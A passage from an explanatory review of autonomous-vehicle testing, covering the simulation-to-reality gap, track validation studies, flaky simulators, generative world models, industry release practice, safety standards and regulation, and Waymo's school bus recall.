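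| Other people's reactions | A car 20 m behind replays a recording at a constant 15 m/s | The car behind runs into the ego vehicle | The driver behind would probably brake |

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first two results false confidence and the third a false alarm. A false alarm wastes engineers' time on a fault the car doesn't have. False confidence is worse, because the car goes onto the road with a fault.

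In a review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real-world driving, 107 compared sensor data or the output of perception software, 96 compared how the car drove (its speed or path, for example), and 37 compared vehicle dynamics. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. There is therefore much more evidence about whether simulated images resemble real ones than about whether simulated test results match real ones. Evidence about images doesn't settle whether test results match, since an image can be wrong in ways that don't affect the driving.

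### A simulator validated for one driving policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, which is the part of the software that decides what the car does. They start from a simulator that has already passed a very demanding check. Taking their probabilities as hourly rates, the argument goes like this:

1. A policy π crashes with probability p on the road and p̂ in the simulator. The two differ by less than 10⁻⁹.
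2. The developer replaces π with a new policy, π′. With a probability of 10⁻⁸, π′ makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash.
3. The simulator may well not model how people react to this manoeuvre, because π never made it. The simulated drivers carry on as usual, and nobody crashes.
4. The simulator therefore underestimates the crash rate of π′ by 10⁻⁸, ten times the error that the check with π allowed.

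The argument refutes the claim that billions of simulated miles can replace billions of real ones. Step 1 alone would take billions of hours of real driving, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary, and the result would apply only to π.

More simulation doesn't solve the problem. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need 300 million simulated hours for a 95% chance of seeing the manoeuvre once, and no simulated crash would draw attention to it. RSS may not catch it either. If the odd manoeuvre is needless braking at less than b_max, the car has followed the rules, which put the blame on a confused driver who hits it from behind.

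The argument is much weaker against more modest uses of simulation. A car's stopping distance on a wet road doesn't depend on which program applies the brakes. A developer who has measured it on a track can keep using the measurement after a software update, as long as the new software brakes only in ways that were measured. Sensor models also carry over if the car still drives in similar places. Models of other drivers' reactions carry over least, because those reactions depend on what the policy does. A simulated test with a stationary obstacle should therefore remain more reliable after a change of policy than one in which the car merges into dense traffic.

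A simulator can also find faults even if its crash rate is unreliable. The developer can check each simulated crash on a track, so a false alarm wastes only one run. Higher failure rates are also easier to check. If the simulator estimates that the failure rate in some manoeuvre is below one in 100, about 300 real runs without a failure would confirm it.

### Twenty-three runs on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this combination of search in simulation and confirmation on a track. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran Apollo 3.5 in the simulator and in a real Lincoln sedan.

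In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so breaking this requirement doesn't always mean a collision.

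About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke it. Fremont and colleagues chose two of these failures, three passes close to failures and two passes well away from them, and repeated each several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Track runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1–6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
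| Failure 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6–3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal pass 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2–7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal pass 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4–14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal pass 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9–6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Clear pass 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8–8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Clear pass 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4–9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

The car also failed on the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) that repeated simulated failures, including one in which it hit the dummy, and it passed in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) that repeated simulated passes. This is good evidence that the search found real faults. The eight people who set up the track needed a day for about 25 runs, so running 1,294 tests there would have been impractical.

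The 93.3% doesn't show that the simulator misses few failures. Even if the 15 runs were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28% among simulated passes. Simulated passes are also far more common than simulated failures. If one in 15 of all the passes would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 85 failures, compared with 16 confirmed ones. The real number is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs used tests chosen for being close to failures. But even if only 2% of the passes would fail, the simulator missed more failures than it correctly found.

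Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The dummy moved at 1 m/s and the first simulated failure broke the limit by only 27 centimetres, so a timing error of about a quarter of a second could change whether the car passed. Fremont and colleagues also list GPS errors in the car's starting position, sparser lidar data in the simulator, and the use of different computers to run Apollo.

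To separate these causes, they took the dummy's actual movements from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope. They also measured the worst mismatch between two runs, counting both metres and seconds. It was between 5 and 11 for a track run and its simulations, and between 1 and 4 among the five simulations themselves. They conclude that their simulator isn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

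The track runs also helped explain the failures. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the planner switched back and forth between giving way and going first.

### Smaller cars, wrong verdicts in both directions

Such comparisons with full-size cars are hard to repeat. *DriveE2E* does not include one, because a real junction never presents the same traffic twice and the models would need adapting to a real car's sensors and controls. Small cars are easier to work with. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used the Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle, to study whether virtual test results transfer to physical driving.

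Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, went further and looked for the part of the simulation that was wrong. They drove a Donkey Car around indoor tracks with stationary obstacles and repeated the tests in three artificial settings. One was an ordinary simulation. In the second, the real car drove but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure:

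| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

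The simulator underestimated driving performance in the first test and overestimated it in the next two. In the first, the end-to-end system failed when given simulated images, even with a real car in place of the simulated one, so the images must have caused the failures. This is plausible because the network had learned only from real camera images.

In the second test, the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in the real world as well as in simulation, so errors in its lidar-based sensing had caused the real-world failures.

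The simulated car also turned differently from the real one. Its turning radius was 45% smaller on left turns, but the difference was only 14% on right turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. The error had little effect in these tests, but it might matter more on a narrower road.

In every test, mixed reality produced the same number of failures as real-world testing. But it needs a physical car and a track, so it can't replace a simulator for thousands of runs. The experiments used only a slow indoor car with no other moving road users, so they didn't test how well a simulator reproduces other drivers' reactions.

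### When the same test gives different verdicts

A simulated test can pass once and fail the next time, even if nobody has changed anything. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a car in CARLA that avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in the next. In another example, a car that had previously driven normally leaves the road, enters a parking lot and crashes into a building.

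Software engineers call a test flaky if repeating it unchanged can give a different verdict. Amini and colleagues found that between 1% and 74% of tests were flaky, depending on which of five combinations of simulator and driving system they used. Tests of lane keeping alone were the most stable. When the researchers ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with one run per test.

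In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the 220 scenarios of the Bench2Drive benchmark ten times each in CARLA. The number of rule violations varied between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). This figure overstates how often the pass/fail verdict changes, since a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though the car fails every time. But collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system, only three of 1,000 scenarios varied.

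In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor data. Most of the variation therefore begins when CARLA sets up the scene, and a tiny difference can then grow. In one cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes got ahead of the ego vehicle before changing lanes and caused a severe collision. In other runs it changed lanes while still behind, and the ego vehicle recovered from a lighter collision.

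Unstable verdicts make a pass criterion hard to interpret. Suppose a new software version has to pass 100 scenarios. It always passes 90 of them, and it fails each of the other ten in one run out of five. Whether the version passes then depends mostly on the rule for repeating tests:

| Rule | Chance that the version passes |
|---|---|
| Run every scenario once | 11% |
| Repeat a failed scenario up to twice, and count any pass | 92% |
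| Run every scenario three times, and require a pass every time | 0.1% |

Variation between runs also makes it harder to compare software versions. If the developer runs all 100 scenarios twice with identical software, there is an 83% chance that at least one scenario passes the first time and fails the second. An engineer who believed the software had changed might spend days looking for the cause. Small differences between driving models on Bench2Drive may also mean little unless someone has repeated the runs.

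One response is to discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% of its tests that were unstable. This makes the remaining results repeatable. But a verdict may also be unstable because the car is close to its limit, and developers should want to examine those cases.

It is better to run each scenario many times and report how often it fails. Ten runs will expose most scenarios that fail one time in five, but a scenario that fails one time in 100 will pass all ten runs 90% of the time.

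Real tests vary as well. On the track, the smallest distance in the second marginal pass ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A perfectly repeatable simulator would show only one of these outcomes. Osikowicz and colleagues accept deliberate randomness, such as drivers who choose between several actions, if the tester controls it with a recorded random seed. An engineer can then see a range of outcomes and still replay any one of them.

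Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system, as they did in the turning tests of *LaWanle*. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore combines several simulators, so that the search for failures doesn't concentrate on the quirks of one. A failure that appears in all of them is less likely to be a false alarm. Agreement on a pass is weaker evidence, because the simulators, like the networks that DeepXplore compares, may share an error. If none of them models a wet road, a car that brakes too late in the rain will pass in all of them.

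### Reconstructed streets and generated video

Traditional simulators draw their surroundings from 3D models that people built, while newer ones learn them from recordings. In a neural reconstruction, a program fits a 3D model to camera images of a real street and then renders the street from positions where the recording car never was. A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned movement, without an explicit 3D model.

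*ZYT-World* (2026) describes such a model for seven cameras. The world model generates a set of images, the driving software plans a movement, and the world model generates the next set to match that movement. This lets developers test software that works directly on camera images in closed loop, without waiting for rare events on the road. The world model has to generate images as fast as the driving software needs them, and mistakes in those images affect every later decision.

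ZYT-World takes as input the change in the car's position and direction at each step, not the brake pressure or steering command, so something else has to calculate how the car responds to those commands. The images don't show whether the car would stop on a wet road, however realistic they are.

Some developers claim that their world models predict real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the company's driving software in a generated world and in real vehicles. According to the paper, the simulator ranked the versions in the same order as the real tests did, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. (The paper doesn't explain the minus signs. Presumably a high score is good in one test and bad in the other.)

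Testing several versions answers the policy-change argument better than validating the simulator with one. But with only six versions, the 95% intervals for the strength of these correlations run from about 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98. The company also presents the two faults as examples and gives no figures for others. A simulator can rank six versions correctly while underestimating how often each one fails. The result suggests that the simulator may help developers choose between versions, but not that it can establish whether the best one is safe.

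*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks realism in two other ways, using 90 recorded events. First, the researchers had the simulated car follow the human driver's recorded path, and it completed every event. Then they gave the planner the original images and the generated versions. The two sets of plans typically ended 15 centimetres apart after four seconds, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99% of the images.

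These are sensible checks, but they mostly guard against false alarms. The first shows that the simulator doesn't make a good driver fail, but not whether it would let a bad one pass. The second compares images along paths that a real car drove, where the world model has the most information. If the planner steers off the recorded path towards the kerb, there is no real image to compare with the generated one.

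The other road users in these simulations follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so the simulation can't show how anyone would react to an unusual manoeuvre. A world model could generate those reactions, but it would have learned from recordings in which such manoeuvres are rare, so it might produce a convincing video of a driver braking in time when a real driver would not.

Both papers report tests that the researchers ran on their own simulations. *LaWanle* evaluates simulators built from recordings more independently. Those simulators disagree, so they can't all be right, but the disagreement doesn't show which is closest to real driving. Finding out would require repeating some of the simulated passes, as well as failures, with a real car, as Fremont and colleagues did for their simulations.

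## How developers and regulators use these tests

Developers combine results from simulators, tracks and public roads when they decide whether to release a driverless car. Regulators differ widely in how much of this evidence they ask to see.

### What nine companies do

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers, and the findings rest on what they said, not on test records. The study is therefore better evidence about which methods companies use than about how common or effective they are. (The survey by Liao and colleagues is larger, but 59% of its respondents worked at research institutes.)

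The interviewees relied mainly on scenario-based testing. Eight of them described running tests in a series of set-ups in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones:

1. *Model in the loop*: a simplified model of the driving function runs in a simulator.
2. *Software in the loop*: the actual driving software runs in the simulator, on an ordinary computer.
3. *Hardware in the loop*: the software runs on the computer that will go into the car, which receives simulated signals.
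4. *Vehicle in the loop*: a real car drives, but some of what it responds to is simulated.

Tests on closed tracks and public roads come last, though testers often go back to an earlier set-up when the software changes. The later set-ups can reveal faults that do not appear in simulation. One interviewee pointed out that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer. If the network also takes a quarter of a second longer to respond, a car at 15 m/s travels almost 4 metres farther before it brakes.

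None of the companies had a single threshold for how much testing was enough. Interviewees mentioned requirements fixed in advance, scenario coverage, mileage targets for each stage of a release, and their engineers' experience. Time and money also limited how much the companies tested. One interviewee regarded official certification scenarios as the minimum and human crash statistics as the higher standard.

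Song and colleagues list 13 problems that weaken confidence in test results. The people they interviewed had partial remedies for several, such as adding recorded traffic to their scenario collections. They had no generally effective way to deal with failures that nobody can reproduce, or to decide what counts as safe enough.

### One carmaker's view of 17 research methods

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at one large car company what they most needed from research. Five of them rated 12 questions for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how an end-to-end design changes the way to test a system and how to argue that testing such a system is complete. The credibility of simulators scored 4.2.

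The researchers then searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed the top two questions. They presented these to 21 practitioners, whose reactions included the following:

| Method | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Estimate a failure rate by subset simulation | Already use similar techniques, but struggle when scenarios have many parameters |
| Calculate the hardest situation the car could still handle | Highly valuable, and close to their current work |
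| Breed scenarios that break traffic rules (AutoFuzz) | Promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings that they can't freely alter |
| Train a program to make the car violate its requirements | Scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Generate video of dangerous traffic for several cameras | Promising, but too complex to fit easily into their tools |
| Alter pixels to mislead steering and acceleration | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record such images |
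| Put a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt | Highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours hide pedestrians from the software |

The objections mostly concerned realism and engineering effort rather than whether the methods find failures. A search program that needs to move every car in a scene is of little use to a company whose scenarios are fixed recordings.

Neuron coverage doesn't appear in the descriptions of any of the 17 methods, but one of them, CoCoMagic, uses the ideas behind DeepXplore and DeepTest. It changes a scenario in a known way and compares how two releases of the same driving system respond. The practitioners thought it could help them check new versions.

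They judged all this from a workshop presentation, without trying the tools, and another company might have had different objections. Still, most of the research doesn't address what this company needs. It can already find failures, but it lacks good grounds for deciding when to stop testing. Sixteen of the 17 papers are about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses how complete the testing is.

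### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo described its release process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers look for hazards in the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet, and set requirements to reduce them.
2. They test the software in chosen scenarios, in simulation and on a closed track.
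3. They run it in simulation through situations recorded on public roads, to estimate how often it would crash and how badly.
4. They test it on public roads.
5. Staff compare the results with the release criteria, and senior managers decide whether to deploy.
6. After the release, the company monitors the fleet and feeds new problems back into the earlier steps.

For the second step, Waymo takes scenarios from human crashes, its own driving and experts' ideas. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo judges the results by comparing the software with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the conflict. Waymo makes this comparison across groups of scenarios, so the software can pass even if it crashes in a scenario where the model driver would not have.

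In a related Waymo study of 16 situations reconstructed from fatal crashes, the software avoided 12 of the collisions and the model driver avoided 10. That is encouraging, but the two-crash difference could easily be due to chance.

A safety case joins such results into one argument. It consists of claims, evidence for each claim, and the reasons why the evidence supports it. Suppose a developer claims that its car crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins. The evidence might be 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, and track tests in which the real car braked like the simulated one. The argument then has to state what else must be true:

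- The simulated cut-ins resemble those on the road, in about the right proportions.
- The car detects other vehicles as reliably on the road as in the simulator.
- Other drivers react to the ego vehicle as the simulator predicts.

The track tests support none of these, so a reviewer can see at once where the developer needs more evidence. This is the main advantage of a safety case over a set of test reports. But a safety case doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and a well-organized argument can still rest on a false assumption.

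In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo extends the argument beyond driving behaviour to vehicle failures and how the company operates its fleet. Its papers explain the procedure but don't give the thresholds and results for every release, so outsiders can't check a particular decision.

### Three standards for the evidence

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. In VerifAI's traffic cone experiment, the insufficiency was the network's failure to detect the cones, and the triggering condition was the orange car behind them.

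ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Falsification can turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. The developer can then change the software or keep the car out of such situations. The developer also has to show that the risk from both known and still unknown scenarios is acceptably low. The standard doesn't set one numerical limit for that risk, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels.

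American regulators have begun to use the same vocabulary. NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the agency called these failures a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, sets out a process for scenario-based evaluation. It groups the causes of danger by the part of the driving task they affect: perceiving the surroundings (fog, for example), dealing with traffic (a cut-in), and controlling the vehicle (an icy bend). The developer looks for reasonably foreseeable combinations of these causes and tests whether the car avoids the crashes that a competent and careful driver could prevent. But the standard's stated scope is limited-access highways,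 so it was not written for the junctions and crosswalks where robotaxis do much of their driving.

IEEE 2846, the third standard from 2022, deals with what a car may assume about other road users. For example, a safety model must include an assumption about how hard a car ahead in the same lane might brake. RSS is one such model, and b_max is its assumption about braking. Jack Weast, who helped write up RSS, chaired the group that drafted the standard.

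IEEE 2846 makes developers' assumptions visible, but it doesn't determine which ones are reasonable on a particular road. It doesn't require developers to use RSS, and it doesn't set a value for b_max, so a developer could follow the standard with either 6 or 8 m/s² if it could justify the choice.

### What the law requires

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted two texts with largely the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is binding on countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they must recognize each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 as a template. The United States and China both voted for it, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but neither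 has to turn it into law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a country's duty as starting a domestic process and giving written reasons if it can't adopt the rules.

Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the underlying treaty, which gives countries six months to object. On that timetable, the regulation has been adopted but is not yet in force as of October 2026.

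Under the new rules, a self-driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to support this with a safety case, which an authority or assessor reviews. Validation must include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

A late amendment recorded by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. This is sensible given the evidence from GoMentum and the indoor cars, where a simulator could be right about one part of the driving and wrong about another. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after deployment and report critical and significant occurrences.

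GlobalAutoRegs notes that the drafters chose to rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass/fail limits. Developers therefore can't simply tune the car to a published list of scenarios. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to scenario testing partly because it allows such tuning. However, much then depends on how well the assessor understands the evidence.

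Governments are still working on the details. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese one raises the question of whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find.

The EU already had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles before they go on sale, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As adopted in 2022, the regulation lists traffic scenarios to consider and requires the authorities to audit the manufacturer's safety concept, carry out tests, and check the credibility of any simulator whose results the manufacturer relies on. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the vehicles perform in service.

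The 2022 text also suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/p rule, showing directly that a system meets this target would take 900 million miles at 30 mph without a death, so a manufacturer seeking its first approval has to argue from scenarios and simulation.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval to sell them. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that the agency has started work on performance requirements. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA has also withdrawn its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary evaluation programme. New guidance to replace the 2017 version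 will also be voluntary, and may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods.

NHTSA has more control over vehicles that don't meet the existing standards, such as those with no brake pedal. Their makers need an exemption, and the agency can attach operating conditions to it and change them as the system develops. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car that meets those standards doesn't need an exemption.

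For other driverless cars, the main federal source of evidence is a 2021 standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Before then, NHTSA often learned of such crashes from the media or the police.

California requires more than the federal government does. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company applying to test must certify that it has tried the system under controlled conditions resembling those in which it will drive, but the DMV doesn't prescribe a list of scenarios. In 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would also require a safety case.

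| | Scenario tests | Evidence that the simulator is credible | Safety case | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | Yes, with scenarios the manufacturer has to justify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer relies on simulation | An audited safety concept | Yes |
| US federal rules | No | No | No | Yes, for certain crashes |
| California | Controlled tests, but no set list | No specific requirement | In the draft rules of 2025 | Yes, for collisions |

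### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car failing to wait for one. The car stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while children were getting off.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had seen the same behaviour. It told Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these were in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to deal with the problem.

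In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles because they might slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. The remedy was another software update, which did not require a workshop visit. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, when there had been more than 20 cases in Austin.

Waymo reported no injuries, so a crash rate would not have revealed the fault. The federal reporting order covers crashes and was not designed to reveal it either. People outside the company noticed it because they had filmed the cars. The UN rules might have brought it to light sooner, but only if the manufacturer or the authority had treated an illegal pass without a crash as a significant occurrence.

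An American recall report has to describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. It doesn't have to list the tests that the software passed before release, so the recall doesn't show which part of Waymo's testing failed. The tests may have had no scenario in which a car started moving again while a school bus's stop arm was still out, which would call for a new scenario. If they did have one, the simulated bus may have been easier to recognize than a real one, which would call for a better simulator, or the test may have counted only collisions as failures, which would call for a different pass criterion.

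The November cases are more informative because they show that whatever tests Waymo ran on its first update were not enough to establish that the cars would stop and stay stopped. A proper test of the repair would rerun the Atlanta case and add new ones, such as a bus that comes from another direction or a stop arm that comes out later. A safety case would have to include those results, but an American regulator could not have required a safety case before the cars went back to driving past schools.
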